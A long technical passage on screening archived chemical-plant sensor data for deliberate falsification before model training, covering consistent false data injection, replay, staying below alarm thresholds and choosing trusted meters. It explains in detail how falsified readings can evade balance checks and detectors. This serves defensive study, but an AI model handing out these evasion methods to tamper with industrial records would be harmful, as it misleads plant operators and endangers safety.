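The attacker must also know the current H, which changes with maintenance and unplanned outages and is normally available only in the control centre. Many of the meters are in protected substations, and the attacker has to alter their readings before the estimator uses them. The linear model is inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the attack's effect, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. In 2009 Liu and colleagues warned of possible blackouts over large areas, but in the 2011 version of the paper they concluded that real-world constraints strictly limit the attacks and that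 they pose no immediate threat to power grids.

Some of these obstacles are smaller in a plant archive. Writing a total mass balance requires only a drawing of which pipe connects to which unit, and no parameters like line impedance. Pipework changes less often than grid switching, although operators do reroute flows. Someone who edits old records can also check the altered values against the balances before anyone screens them.

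### Errors that look like other errors

Chemical engineers had worked out the same algebra by 1998 while trying to locate broken meters. In *Data Reconciliation and Instrumentation Upgrade. Overview and Challenges*, Bagajewicz explains the equivalency theory he developed with Jiang. Two sets of gross errors are equivalent if they have the same effect on reconciliation, in which case no test of the balances can show which set is real.

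His example is a plant with six measured streams, three of which form a recycle loop. The readings around the loop are 18, 4 and 7, and at least three pairs of faulty meters could explain them.

| | Stream 2 | Stream 4 | Stream 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 18 | 4 | 7 |
| True flow if meters 4 and 5 are wrong | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| True flow if meters 2 and 4 are wrong | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| True flow if meters 2 and 5 are wrong | 16 | 4 | 4 |

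From one row of true flows to another, all three flows change by the same amount. Faster circulation around a loop doesn't change what enters or leaves it, so the balances can't determine the circulation rate. If only total mass is balanced, every such loop in the flowsheet gives a consistent direction. The outside world counts as a unit, so a path from an inlet to an outlet is also a loop. In these terms, a consistent falsification is a set of errors equivalent to no errors.

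The theory also shows how several false readings can look like one faulty meter. If someone raises the readings for streams 2 and 4 by 3 each, the imbalances are the same as if the meter on stream 5 read 3 too low. Bagajewicz regards such cases as less likely because they need errors of equal size, but that holds only for independent faults. In the four-stream unit, raising the readings for streams 1, 3 and 4 by the same percentage would make the accurate meter on stream 2 look faulty.

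*Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) describes an attack on power grids called data framing. The attacker deliberately triggers the alarm with false readings, chosen so that the software removes genuine readings instead. The remaining readings look consistent, but the resulting estimate can be wrong by any amount. Process software may be vulnerable to the same attack, since Bagajewicz reports that commercial packages mostly delete one suspect measurement at a time and test again. If falsification is possible, it is safer to set aside the whole segment for investigation than to delete the flagged reading and train on the rest.

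### Staying below the alarm limit

A consistent falsification of the four-stream unit can't change the ratio of one flow to another. Someone who wants to change a ratio has to violate the balances, but can keep the violation too small to trigger the alarm. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised attack. They proved that when the attacker can't make a perfectly consistent change, the possible error has an upper bound, which grows with the gap between the residual and the alarm threshold. The falsifier needs to know that threshold as well as the balances.

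The choice of test determines how far falsified values can deviate without being detected. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, calculated how far an attacker could push a controlled process without raising an alarm. In their model, the attacker can replace every sensor value, and so can remove the random noise and use the full alarm threshold for a constant bias.

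They compared three tests. One applies a chi-squared limit to each sample, and another sums the chi-squared statistic over a moving window. The third, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the statistic exceeds a value near its normal average. The table applies these tests to the four-stream unit, along with a fourth that averages the imbalances before squaring them. Tests that need a false alarm rate use 5%. The table assumes the noise is independent from one minute to the next.

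| Test | Largest constant error on stream 2 without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Each one-minute reading separately | 6.0% |
| Sum of the statistic over 60 readings | 4.1% |
| CUSUM | 3.7% |
| Statistic of the average imbalances over 60 readings | 0.8% |

For the windowed test, Tunga and colleagues' formula divides the bias by the window length, but their no-alarm condition implies dividing by its square root. The published formula therefore understates how much bias an attacker could add without raising an alarm, so the table uses the square root.

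Summing squares lets a falsifier hide a constant bias, because real measurement noise also adds to the total and the bias can replace it. Averaging first cancels most of the noise but keeps the bias. Persistent noise and calibration error would raise the last figure, as they did for a single false meter, but a screen for archived data should still average before squaring.

### Copied and simulated segments

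A falsifier can also fill a gap in the data with genuine readings from an earlier period at the same plant. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attacks on control systems by what the attacker must know, read and alter. In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine sensor data and plays it back later. This requires no knowledge of how the plant works, only the ability to read and write the same channels. The Stuxnet malware, which reportedly infected an industrial control system, had a replay mode.

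Someone can falsify an archive by copying one day's records over another's. If the copy includes every tag, it satisfies every balance as well as the original did, along with every other physical relationship between the tags. Training data drawn from that archive would include the copied day twice and omit the day it replaced.

Teixeira and colleagues note that replay may be detectable when it covers only some of the channels, and avoiding detection may then require knowledge of the process. In the tank example, if someone replaces today's outflow of 47 tonnes an hour with a reading of 42 from another day, the imbalance jumps by 5 tonnes an hour. Even a complete copy has to match the surrounding data where it starts and ends. If the tank held 95 tonnes when the copied segment begins and the copy starts at 120, the record shows a gain of 25 tonnes between consecutive readings.

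A simulator built on mass and energy balances produces values that satisfy them automatically, but falsifying data this way requires far more knowledge. Of the attacks that Teixeira and colleagues classify, the covert attack requires the most, namely full knowledge of the plant, its controller and its anomaly detector. Few outsiders would have that, but an insider might have access to much of it because engineering departments often keep a simulation of their own plant.

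### What the archive reveals about the balances

Keeping the flowsheet secret gives little protection against someone who can read the historian. As a plant changes state, its flows move only in ways the balances allow. Any weighted sum of readings that stays near zero throughout is probably a balance. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks such weighted sums by how much they vary. Those that hardly vary give the balances, and the rest span the consistent directions.

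Narasimhan and Bhatt recommend PCA for a legitimate purpose, reconciling data from plants whose balances or meter precisions are undocumented. An iterative version of the method also estimates the noise covariance. They assume that the data contain no gross errors and come from at least as many distinct steady states as there are measured variables. An archive covering years of normal operation may well meet the second condition, but data from a plant that has always run at the same rate reveal much less.

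Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker who can work out the space in which the readings move can find an undetectable change without knowing H, if one exists for the meters the attacker controls. Under some conditions, the attacker needs access to only some of the readings. The attacks use a linear model and are not guaranteed to work under the nonlinear equations of a real grid, but Kim and colleagues report that they worked well in nonlinear simulations of the 14-bus and 118-bus systems.

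### Checks beyond the usual tests

Standard tests detect imbalances that are too large. A screen can also check for imbalances that are too small, repeated records, and values that conflict with something other than a balance. Each method suits a different kind of falsification.

| Check | Consistent change to real readings | Complete copy of another segment | Simulated values |
|---|---|---|---|
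| Imbalances too small or too regular | Passes | Passes | Fails if the noise is wrong |
| Search for repeated noise | Passes | Fails | Passes if the noise is new |
| Valve positions and equipment curves | Fails unless those tags change too | Passes | Passes if the simulator includes them |
| Records kept outside the archive | Fails if they cover the same quantity | Fails if the two days differed | Fails if they cover the same quantity |

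A lower-tail test flags data that satisfy the balances too closely. With three balances, the global statistic for one genuine snapshot falls below 0.35 only 5% of the time. One low value is weak evidence, but over 60 independent genuine snapshots the statistics should add up to about 180, and the total falls below 139 only 1% of the time. If a simulator's noise were 20% too small, the total for 60 of its snapshots would fall below 139 in 97% of cases. If the noise were 10% too small, that would happen in only about a third of cases.

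A normal hourly total of the test statistic doesn't rule out falsification. In the model of Tunga and colleagues, the attacker avoids a CUSUM alarm by holding the statistic steady at about its normal average. For the four-stream unit that average is 3 per minute, so the hour's total is a normal 180. In unfalsified data, the statistic scatters around 3 with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so comparing whole distributions could reveal the attack. Tunga and colleagues think a live alarm would take too long to collect enough samples for that comparison, but a screen that runs before training has the time.

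Good closure can also have an innocent cause, such as an overestimate of the meters' noise or a tag that the control system calculated from the balance itself. Comparing a segment with its neighbours helps to rule out both causes, since either would normally affect the neighbours too. A falsifier who adds a consistent change to genuine readings preserves their noise and so passes the lower-tail test.

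Copies are easier to find, because real noise almost never repeats. If a meter's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and its readings are stored to the nearest 0.1, two independent readings match only 5.6% of the time, even when the true flow is constant. A year of one-minute data contains about 140 billion pairs of starting points, but the chance that any two runs of 12 readings match is still only roughly 1 in 7,000. Persistent noise makes matches more common, and historian compression can produce long flat stretches, so the search should use tags with visible noise.

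A search for copied days should compare the imbalances as well as the readings. Suppose someone copies a day and disguises it by raising all its flows by amounts that themselves balance. The readings no longer match the original day's, but the imbalances still do. Adding fresh noise to every tag would break the exact match, but if that noise were as strong as the original noise, the copied imbalances would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with the originals, and the global statistic would average 6 instead of 3. To escape both checks, the falsifier would have to remove the old noise and replace it with convincing new noise, which comes close to building a simulator.

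Equipment provides information about scale that the balances lack. The flow of a liquid through a control valve at a fixed opening varies roughly with the square root of the pressure drop. A 5% rise in flow should therefore come with about a 10% rise in pressure drop, or with a wider opening. If the archive shows neither, the falsified table for the four-stream unit is suspect. A pump's curve of pressure against flow can be used in the same way. These relationships are less exact than conservation of mass, since valves wear and pumps foul. If a curve is accurate only to 10%, it won't expose a 5% change. A falsifier with access to the pressure and valve tags could also alter those to match.

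Dynamics add another constraint. A real tank or column takes time to respond, so an offset that appears in a single minute may conflict with a model of that response. But Teixeira and colleagues show that a bias introduced slowly can stay below a dynamic detector's alarm limit. They also describe false control signals that drive the process away from its proper state while the measured outputs hardly change. Designing these signals requires an exact model of the plant, but they show that dynamic equations also have undetectable directions.

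Someone who can rewrite every tag and has an accurate simulator with realistic noise could satisfy all the checks that use only the archive. Other records may still contradict the falsified values. If the archive overstates production by 5%, the extra product should appear in a storage tank, on a customer's meter or in the shipping documents.

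## How much redundancy the screen needs

The number of outside records or other trusted measurements a plant needs depends on how tightly its balances tie its readings together. Engineers can use the null space of A to calculate the smallest number of readings someone could change and still pass every balance, and the smallest number the plant must protect to prevent this.

### Readings that no balance checks

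In the 1970s and 1980s, Stanley and Mah worked out which quantities a plant's instruments can determine and which readings they can check. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* summarises the theory. A flow is observable if the measurements and balances together determine it uniquely. A measurement is redundant if every observable flow would remain observable without it, and non-redundant otherwise.

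Meter j's reading is redundant if aⱼ, its column of A, is nonzero after engineers have eliminated the unmeasured flows. At least one balance then contains the reading, and the other readings in that balance determine what it should be. If aⱼ is zero, no balance contains the reading, so changing it does not change Ay. Someone can therefore falsify a non-redundant reading alone, by any amount, without affecting any test.

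When the only balances are for total mass, the flowsheet shows which readings are non-redundant. If a loop of pipes has no meters, its flows are unobservable, and if it has exactly one, that meter is non-redundant. (A path from an inlet to an outlet also counts as a loop.) If a loop has two meters, someone can change both readings by the same amount without violating the balances, and if it has three, they must change all three.

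Tamhane and Mah's ten-unit network contains several of these cases. Its five remaining balances only require certain meters to agree.

| Meters | What the balances require | Readings a falsifier must change together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | Equal flows | 2 |
| 4 and 7 | Equal flows | 2 |
| 6 and 10 | Equal flows | 2 |
| 5, 8 and 9 | Equal flows | 3 |

A meter on the first unit's unmeasured outlet could fix the weakest point. It would complete the balance around that unit, so a falsifier who changed meter 1 would have to change at least one other reading too. Three of the unmeasured streams form a loop, and a meter on any of them would make all three flows observable, but it would not help the screen because no other reading could be used to check it.

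A level gauge can be partly redundant. The tank balance uses the change in level, not the level itself, so adding the same amount to every stored level leaves every imbalance unchanged. If the offset covers the whole archive, there is also no jump at its start or end to reveal it.

### The fewest readings a falsifier must change

Let s be the number of readings in the smallest consistent falsification, which is the fewest nonzero entries in any nonzero d with Ad = 0. If the readings had no noise, knowing s would be enough to answer two questions.

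Any q false readings are detectable if s is greater than q. A change to q or fewer readings then involves too few readings to lie in the null space, so it must disturb at least one balance.

Identifying the false readings requires s to be greater than 2q. Suppose two different falsifications, d and d′, each change at most q readings and produce the same imbalances. Then A(d − d′) = 0, so d − d′ is a consistent falsification of at most 2q readings, which is impossible if s is greater than 2q. If s is 2q or less, the smallest consistent falsification splits into two parts of at most q readings each. Adding one part to the true readings then gives the same imbalances as subtracting the other from them.

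In the four-stream unit with all three component balances, every consistent falsification changes all four flows by the same percentage, so s is 4. Up to three false readings are detectable, but only one is identifiable. For example, raising the readings for streams 1 and 2 by 5% of their true flows has the same effect on the balances as lowering those for streams 3 and 4 by 5%, so the balances can't show which pair is false. With fewer balances, fewer false readings are detectable and identifiable, and how many depends on which balances are missing.

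| Balances used | Consistent directions | Smallest consistent falsification | False readings always detectable | False readings always identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total mass only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total mass and component 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total mass and component 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All three components | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Component 2 adds less to the screen than component 1 because it makes up 10% of both stream 2 and stream 4. Raising both streams' readings by the same amount still satisfies the component 2 balance and the total balance. Component 1 makes up 60% of one stream and 70% of the other, so the same change violates the component 1 balance.

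Power engineers use a version of s for individual readings. Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson, in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks*, defined the security index of a measurement as the fewest readings an attacker must change to falsify that one without raising the risk of an alarm. The smallest index in the system is s. In their example, a grid with four buses and five power-flow measurements, one measurement has an index of 1, two have 2, and two have 3.

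The usual measure of redundancy in power systems, which counts how many readings contribute to the estimate of each flow, did not predict those numbers. An attacker could falsify the power entering at bus 1 by changing only two readings, even though it looked well protected because its estimate drew on four of the five. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that ordinary redundancy analysis is not suitable for judging security, and *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (2012) gives the same warning.

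Calculating the index can be slow, because in general the only sure method is to try combinations of readings. For total mass balances it is easy, because the shortest loop through the meter gives the index. Component balances need the general search, but a plant with 43 readings has only about 137,000 groups of four or fewer, which a computer can check quickly.

The threshold of 2q also appears in control theory. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, considered a system in which someone has replaced up to q sensor signals with arbitrary values. They proved that a program can recover the system's true state exactly when any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors over the period observed. No system can therefore tolerate false values from half or more of its sensors.

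Fawzi and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, since taking over a new one takes time. This assumption is less realistic for an archive, where an editor might change one tag on Monday and another on Tuesday. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) dropped it and found the same maximum, just under half of the sensors.

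Checking readings over time can make falsification much harder. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) stacks successive readings into one long list and defines a security index for the whole list. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) gives an example of a 14-bus grid where altering four readings can evade a check of each snapshot. A check that also uses the equations for how the grid changes over time can detect any falsification, however many readings the attacker alters, provided that one angle measurement is genuine.

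Plants may gain less from this approach because operators and upstream units keep changing the flows. In the tank example, each new hour adds a balance, but it also adds an inflow and an outflow that the previous hour does not determine, so someone can still lower both flow readings together. A dynamic check helps most where the equipment's physics, rather than an operator's decision, determines what happens next.

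### How many measurements to trust

Counting readings assumes a limit on how many the falsifier can alter. Someone with write access to the archive may be able to alter all of them, so it is more useful to determine which measurements the falsifier must be unable to change.

The balances rule out every consistent falsification if the measurements the falsifier can't alter, together with the balances, are enough to calculate every other measured flow. To express this condition algebraically, let k be the number of consistent directions, which equals the number of measured flows minus the number of independent balances. Let the k columns of a matrix N span the null space, so that every consistent falsification has the form d = Nc. The entries of d for the trusted measurements must be zero. If N_T contains the rows of N for those measurements, the condition is that N_T c = 0 only when c = 0.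 This requires N_T to have rank k, so the plant needs at least k trusted measurements, including k where none can be calculated from the others.

With only the total mass balance, the four-stream unit needs trusted measurements on any three streams. Trusting only two doesn't raise s, because someone can still change the other two readings together. With all three component balances, one trusted measurement on any stream is enough. With the total mass and component 2 balances, the unit needs two, but trusting streams 1 and 3 isn't enough because someone can still change the readings on streams 2 and 4 together. The ten-unit network needs five, one from each row of its table. Trusting both meter 2 and meter 3 would waste one of them.

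Measurement noise makes some trusted meters much more useful than others. As in data framing, raising the other three flows by the same percentage makes the trusted meter look faulty. The screen can therefore detect the change only as well as it could detect a bias in that meter.

If stream 2 is trusted, a falsifier who raises the other flows by about 5.3% has an even chance of being detected on a single snapshot. If the trusted stream is instead the small, noisy stream 1, the increase must be about 25% for the same chance of detection, even though both choices satisfy the rank condition. Engineers who can secure only one meter should therefore choose the one that most precisely determines the overall scale of the unit's flows.

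Research on power grids found the same condition. Bobba and colleagues showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that protecting a basic set of measurements, one just large enough to determine the state of the grid, is necessary and sufficient for detecting the attacks that Liu and colleagues described. They also considered measuring or verifying some state variables independently instead of protecting more meters.

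Kim and Poor (2011), in *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids*, likewise found that securing a small subset of measurements can defend a grid. That subset can still include many meters. The 300-bus test system has about 300 unknown angles, so a basic set would contain roughly a quarter of its 1,122 meters. Choosing the subset is a hard combinatorial problem for a large grid, so they proposed a fast greedy algorithm to select it. A second greedy algorithm places secure phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly.

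If the budget doesn't cover protecting a full set of meters, engineers can calculate what partial protection achieves. *On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem* (2012) recalculates the security index assuming that certain measurements can't be altered. For a plant, the same calculation would show whether protecting one more meter makes an important reading harder to falsify.

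All these results treat a measurement as either trusted or not. Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, argue that no meter is fully protected, and that whether an attacker can compromise one depends on how much the defender spends on protecting it. A screen should therefore record why each measurement is trusted, and engineers should repeat the calculation with the least secure one removed from the trusted set.

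### What temperatures and analysers add

Tamhane and Mah treat energy as one more component, with its own balance. That balance can add redundancy, but it also brings in temperature readings, each of which someone could falsify.

In a heat exchanger, a hot stream passes heat to a cold one through a wall. If both streams are water with constant heat capacity and no heat escapes, the hot flow times its fall in temperature equals the cold flow times its rise. This one equation links six readings (two flows and four temperatures), so the readings can change in five independent directions and still satisfy it. A falsifier needs to change only two readings, but it would take five trusted measurements to rule out every consistent falsification. The table shows two ways to falsify the same exchanger, with flows in tonnes an hour and temperatures in °C.

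| | Genuine | Both flows changed | One flow and one temperature changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot flow | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Hot inlet temperature | 90 | 90 | 96 |
| Hot outlet temperature | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cold flow | 75 | 90 | 90 |
| Cold inlet temperature | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cold outlet temperature | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hot flow × temperature fall | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Cold flow × temperature rise | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

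The energy balance is more useful when other evidence fixes some of its terms. If all four temperatures are trusted, the ratio of the two flows must be 1.5, so one trusted flow meter is enough to check the other. If mass balances and trusted meters elsewhere in the plant fix both flows, three trusted temperatures are enough to check the fourth.

An equation for the rate of heat transfer might provide a second check, but it contains a coefficient that falls as deposits build up on the wall. Greg Stanley and Associates describe a method that estimates such slowly changing quantities from successive readings, using what Stanley and Mah called temporal redundancy. In the falsification that changes both flows, the apparent coefficient jumps by 20%, which fouling can't explain. However, the real coefficient also rises with flow. If it grows with flow to the power 0.8, as is usual in turbulent flow,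 a genuine 20% increase in flow would raise it by about 16%, leaving a discrepancy of only about 4%.

A reading can also lose its redundancy in an energy balance for part of the archive. When two streams of water mix, moving 5 tonnes an hour from one inlet flow reading to the other still satisfies the mass balance. The same change alters the energy balance by 5 times the difference between the inlet temperatures, which is 200 if they are 60 and 20 °C but zero if both are 40 °C. Engineers should therefore calculate the counts for each segment's operating conditions, not once for the plant.

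Composition readings strengthen the screen only if they are accurate. The count of four flow meters for the four-stream unit assumes exact compositions. Suppose a falsifier raises the flow readings for streams 2 and 4 by 0.5 each, or 10% and 13%. With exact compositions, the altered readings are about 4.7 standard deviations from the nearest set of flows that balances, so the tests would very probably flag them. But if the falsifier can also change the analyser reading on stream 4 from 70% to 68.9% for component 1, and from 20% to 21.1% for component 3, all three balances close again. The falsifier then needs to alter only two flow meters and one analyser, instead of four flow meters. An analyser that nobody has altered, but that is wrong by one percentage point, could hide much of the same change.

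Reactions also reduce the number of balances available to check the readings. Tamhane and Mah note that the extent of a reaction, meaning how far it has proceeded, is usually unmeasured. An ammonia reactor has balances for nitrogen, hydrogen and ammonia, but one of the three is needed to calculate the extent, which leaves two for checking.

A wrong balance model also weakens every count, because each missing equation adds a way to change the readings while still satisfying the remaining balances. Each unknown loss that the screen accepts as an explanation has the same effect. If operators routinely attribute an imbalance in the tank to evaporation, the tank's only balance no longer checks anything, and someone can falsify any of the three readings alone. *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (Sandberg and Teixeira, 2016) proves a general version of this result.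 It allows unknown disturbances to act on the system and counts an attack as undetectable if some disturbance could have produced the same readings. When there are at least as many independent disturbances as measurements, an attacker can target any signal without touching another.

### Duplicate sensors and shared access

Plants often measure a critical quantity with three transmitters and use the middle value. Control Global's trade article *The ins and outs of safety instrumented systems* explains that this protects against any single failure, and that the reading furthest from the middle is the most likely to be wrong. With only two transmitters, a disagreement would not show which was right.

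Three duplicate transmitters have an s of 3, so the screen can detect two false readings and identify one. If two of the three are false and agree, the middle value is false and the genuine transmitter appears to be the faulty one. Engineers accept that risk because independent faults seldom coincide. If each transmitter had a 1% chance of being faulty at a given moment, the chance of all three being faulty at once would be one in a million.

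That calculation doesn't apply when a person falsifies the readings. Cardenas (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security Knowledge Area*, points out that protections against faults generally assume independent, non-malicious failures, and that wrong assumptions give an adversary the easiest way around a defence. Kravchik and colleagues note that an attacker can falsify a sensor without entering the protected network by replacing it, reprogramming it, influencing it from outside, or sending false data along its cable. Someone who can do this to one of three transmitters on the same pipe can probably do it to the other two.

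A more realistic count would be the fewest acts of access that together expose all the readings needed for a consistent falsification. If the meters on streams 1 and 2 report to one controller and those on streams 3 and 4 to another, a falsifier can compromise two controllers rather than four meters. If both controllers accept the same engineering password, the count is one. Using sensors of different types, from different suppliers and on different networks raises the count, but putting three identical sensors in the same cabinet does not.

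Physically separating the sensors does not protect against falsification in the archive. The historian stores every tag in one database, and an administrator who can rewrite one tag can usually rewrite them all. All the plant's instruments then form a single group, and only records that the administrator cannot alter count as trusted.

Calculated readings can also look more independent than they are. *Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024) describes a Norwegian oil field with three flow estimates for each well: one from a physical meter, one from a physics-based simulation that uses pressures and temperatures, and one from a machine-learning model trained on production data. Engineers tune such simulations to match real measurements. If someone had falsified the meter's history before the tuning and training, both calculated estimates could reproduce the false values and appear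 to confirm them.

### Readings kept outside the historian

Sales meters, laboratory results and stock counts are the most promising trusted measurements because different people often keep them in separate systems for other purposes. Sjulstad and colleagues note that in oil production, the meters that determine sales, taxes and royalties must also meet strict accuracy requirements. But each of these records covers only some of the consistent directions.

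A sales meter usually measures a total. If ten wells feed one sales meter, there are eleven readings and one balance, so there are ten independent ways to change the readings without violating the balance. Trusting the sales meter removes one of them. Someone can no longer inflate the output of the whole field, but can still move production from one well's record to another's. A model that predicts total output might be safe, but a model that predicts how each well responds to its valve would not be. The plant would need trusted measurements on nine of the ten wells to rule out the nine remaining ways.

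Stock counts leave a similar gap in time, because counts at the start and end of a 30-day month check only the sum of 720 hourly balances. They are very sensitive to a constant bias, since a 1% error in a flow of 50 tonnes an hour adds up to 360 tonnes over the month. But they can't detect a falsifier who adds 5 tonnes an hour on one day and subtracts the same amount on another. A model trained on that data could learn a false response to whatever else changed between those days.

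Laboratory results can provide trusted compositions, which the component balances need most. One sample a day can't check every hour, but a falsifier who doesn't know when samples will be taken can't safely restrict the false data to the hours between them. The laboratory record is independent only if nobody copies its values from the historian or adjusts them to agree with an online analyser. Unannounced sampling by an outside inspector would be an even stronger check.

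Engineers could use these gaps to decide where to spend money on instruments. They could start by calculating the security index of each reading that the model will use, treating everything in the historian as alterable and the outside records as fixed. A reading needs no further protection from changes that satisfy every balance if none of those changes can affect it. For the other readings, the null space shows which flows can still change, and a new measurement should go on the one that the plant can measure precisely and record separately. In the four-stream unit, that would be stream 2, with its readings sent to a system that the historian's administrators can't edit.

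## Simulation studies of false sensor data in chemical plants

Researchers know the true value of every quantity in a simulated plant, so they can falsify a reading and count how often a detector flags it. They have mostly done this to protect running plants rather than training data. Their detectors go beyond steady-state tests by using dynamic models, which describe how a level, temperature or pressure changes from one reading to the next.

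*D4R* (Reibelt, Matthes and Hagenmeyer, 2026) is the study closest to a balance screen. It adapts data reconciliation to changing processes and compares how well the adapted version and older methods detect cyberattacks.

### Several time steps in one matrix

Direct discrete dynamic data reconciliation (D4R) treats readings of the same meter at different times as separate entries in one list. For the tank, let M be the contents at the start of each hour, and F and G the inflow and outflow during that hour. Two hours of data then give two balances.

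| | M₀ | F₀ | G₀ | M₁ | F₁ | G₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second hour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

M₁ appears in both rows, which links the two hours. The table replaces the matrix A, and the formula for reconciled values and the tests of the imbalances stay the same.

Many units respond gradually, so their equations need more than a running total. Reibelt and colleagues write them as

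x(k+1) = A_d x(k) + B_d u(k),

where k counts time steps, x lists the plant's states, such as levels and temperatures, and u lists its inputs, such as a feed rate. Each time step adds a block of rows containing A_d, B_d and −I (the identity matrix with its sign reversed), shifted to the right of the previous block. Relations without storage, such as a pipe junction, go in as extra rows. An earlier version of the method, from 2021, covered only the dynamic relations.

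### Why a Kalman filter can hide a slow error

The Kalman filter is the usual tool for estimating a changing state from noisy data. At each step it predicts the state from the previous estimate and the known inputs, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. The gain, which sets the size of that correction, depends on how noisy the measurements are compared with the model.

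Reibelt and colleagues compared D4R with the Kalman filter and four other methods.

| Method | What it treats as correct | Uses later readings | Result satisfies the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4R | Model | Yes | Yes |
| Polynomial fit, then reconciliation | Model | Yes | Yes |
| Reconciliation of changes between readings | Model | No | Yes |
| Average of two neighbouring reconciliations | Model | Yes | No |
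| Kalman filter | Inputs | No | No |
| "Dynamic data reconciliation" | Inputs | No | No |

The name "dynamic data reconciliation" is misleading, because the best-known method called that is a relative of the Kalman filter with a fixed gain. When buying software for a screen, it helps to check which kind it uses. The polynomial method smooths the data before applying the balances, which can remove evidence of falsification.

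Reibelt and colleagues used a linear system with four states for their main demonstration. Its equations would fit a stream that passes through one vessel, splits 25:75 between two others and recombines in a fourth. The input was a sine wave, and they added normally distributed noise to every variable. When one reading contained a slowly growing error, the Kalman filter's estimate drifted with it, and the difference between the reading and the estimate kept oscillating around zero. D4R forced the reconciled values to satisfy the equations throughout, so the difference between the reading and its reconciled value grew with the error.

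The tank example shows why this happens. Suppose someone edits the stored level so that it drifts above the true level by 0.3 tonnes an hour. With the noise levels assumed earlier, the filter's gain is 0.96, so each hour it corrects 96% of the gap between its prediction and the false reading. The gap settles at 0.31 tonnes, or 0.42 standard deviations, however long the falsification lasts. After four days, though, the stored level is 29 tonnes too high. Noise in the total flow over those 96 hours has a standard deviation of only 6.9 tonnes, so the mismatch between the flows and the level is 4.2 standard deviations.

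Averaging the Kalman filter's 96 hourly prediction errors also gives 4.2 standard deviations, so the errors contain evidence that testing each hour separately misses. A plant that already runs the filter could therefore keep it and test long averages of its prediction errors.

A more basic difference is which values each method allows to be wrong. The filter's equations treat the inputs as exact, although an attacker may well falsify them. To look for a faulty sensor, the designer usually adds its error to the model as another unknown, and so must choose in advance which sensors to check. D4R can test every reading, including the inputs.

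D4R treats the model as exact, so a leak of 0.3 tonnes an hour, or a 0.6% calibration error in one of the tank's flow meters, would produce the same growing mismatch as the edited level. Kalman filters tolerate such slow imperfections, which is one reason control engineers like them. A screen that uses a long window will detect more slow falsifications, but it will also flag more worn meters.

### How far the comparison goes

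Reibelt and colleagues conclude that D4R outperforms the other methods and is ready for use in detecting attacks. They support this with plots from small linear examples and reasoning about each method's properties. They give no detection rates, false alarm rates or delays, and they leave validation on real systems and extension to nonlinear systems to future work.

They also did not test a falsifier who changes several readings to fit the model. In their four-state example, faking a lasting 10% increase in throughput would require changing the input and all four states, each with the right delay. That is harder than scaling a single snapshot, but someone with the model could calculate the changes.

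A temporary change can be much simpler because the equations in a window don't fix the initial state. If the false readings begin exactly at the start of the window, an offset in the fourth state alone satisfies every equation, as long as it fades at that vessel's natural rate. Starting the window a little earlier would expose the jump. Segments chosen for training should therefore be screened together with the data on either side of them.

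### A running total on the Tennessee Eastman plant

Control engineers have long used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation modelled on a real chemical plant, as a benchmark. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues used a simplified version with a single reactor that turns two gases into a liquid product. The reactor normally runs at 2,700 kPa and becomes unsafe above 3,000 kPa. When they forced the pressure reading to its minimum, the controller closed the purge valve to raise the pressure, and the true pressure passed 3,000 kPa after about 20 hours.

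Their detector uses a linear model to predict each reading from the controller's commands. It then keeps a running total S for each sensor, a version of the CUSUM test:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |reading − prediction| − b).

The constant b is slightly larger than the average prediction error in 10,000 runs without an attack. For pressure, b is 4.1 kPa. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold. The table shows the average delay when the attacker multiplied a reading by 0.9 or 0.5.

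| Reading | Threshold | Delay, 10% too low | Delay, 50% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production rate | 50 | 0.5 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Pressure | 5,000 | 1.8 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Reactant A in the purge gas | 100 | 2.0 hours | 0.4 hours |

The delay grows in proportion to the threshold. Because the reactor takes so long to become dangerous, Cárdenas and colleagues could accept a longer delay, so they doubled the thresholds for pressure and reactant A. They then had no false alarms in 1,000 runs of 40 hours. With thresholds one-tenth as high as the final ones, the three sensors produced 61, 106 and 53 alarms. Krotofil (2023), in *Security of Cyber Physical Systems*, notes that the simplified simulation has no sensor noise and covers only steady operation, so the detector would probably perform worse in a real plant.

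Cárdenas and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew the model, the thresholds and the controller's commands. These attackers could stay below the threshold for 20 hours, whether they altered the readings abruptly, by a constant amount, or slowly at first and more sharply at the end. None made the reactor unsafe at the chosen settings, but an archive would still contain 20 hours of false readings.

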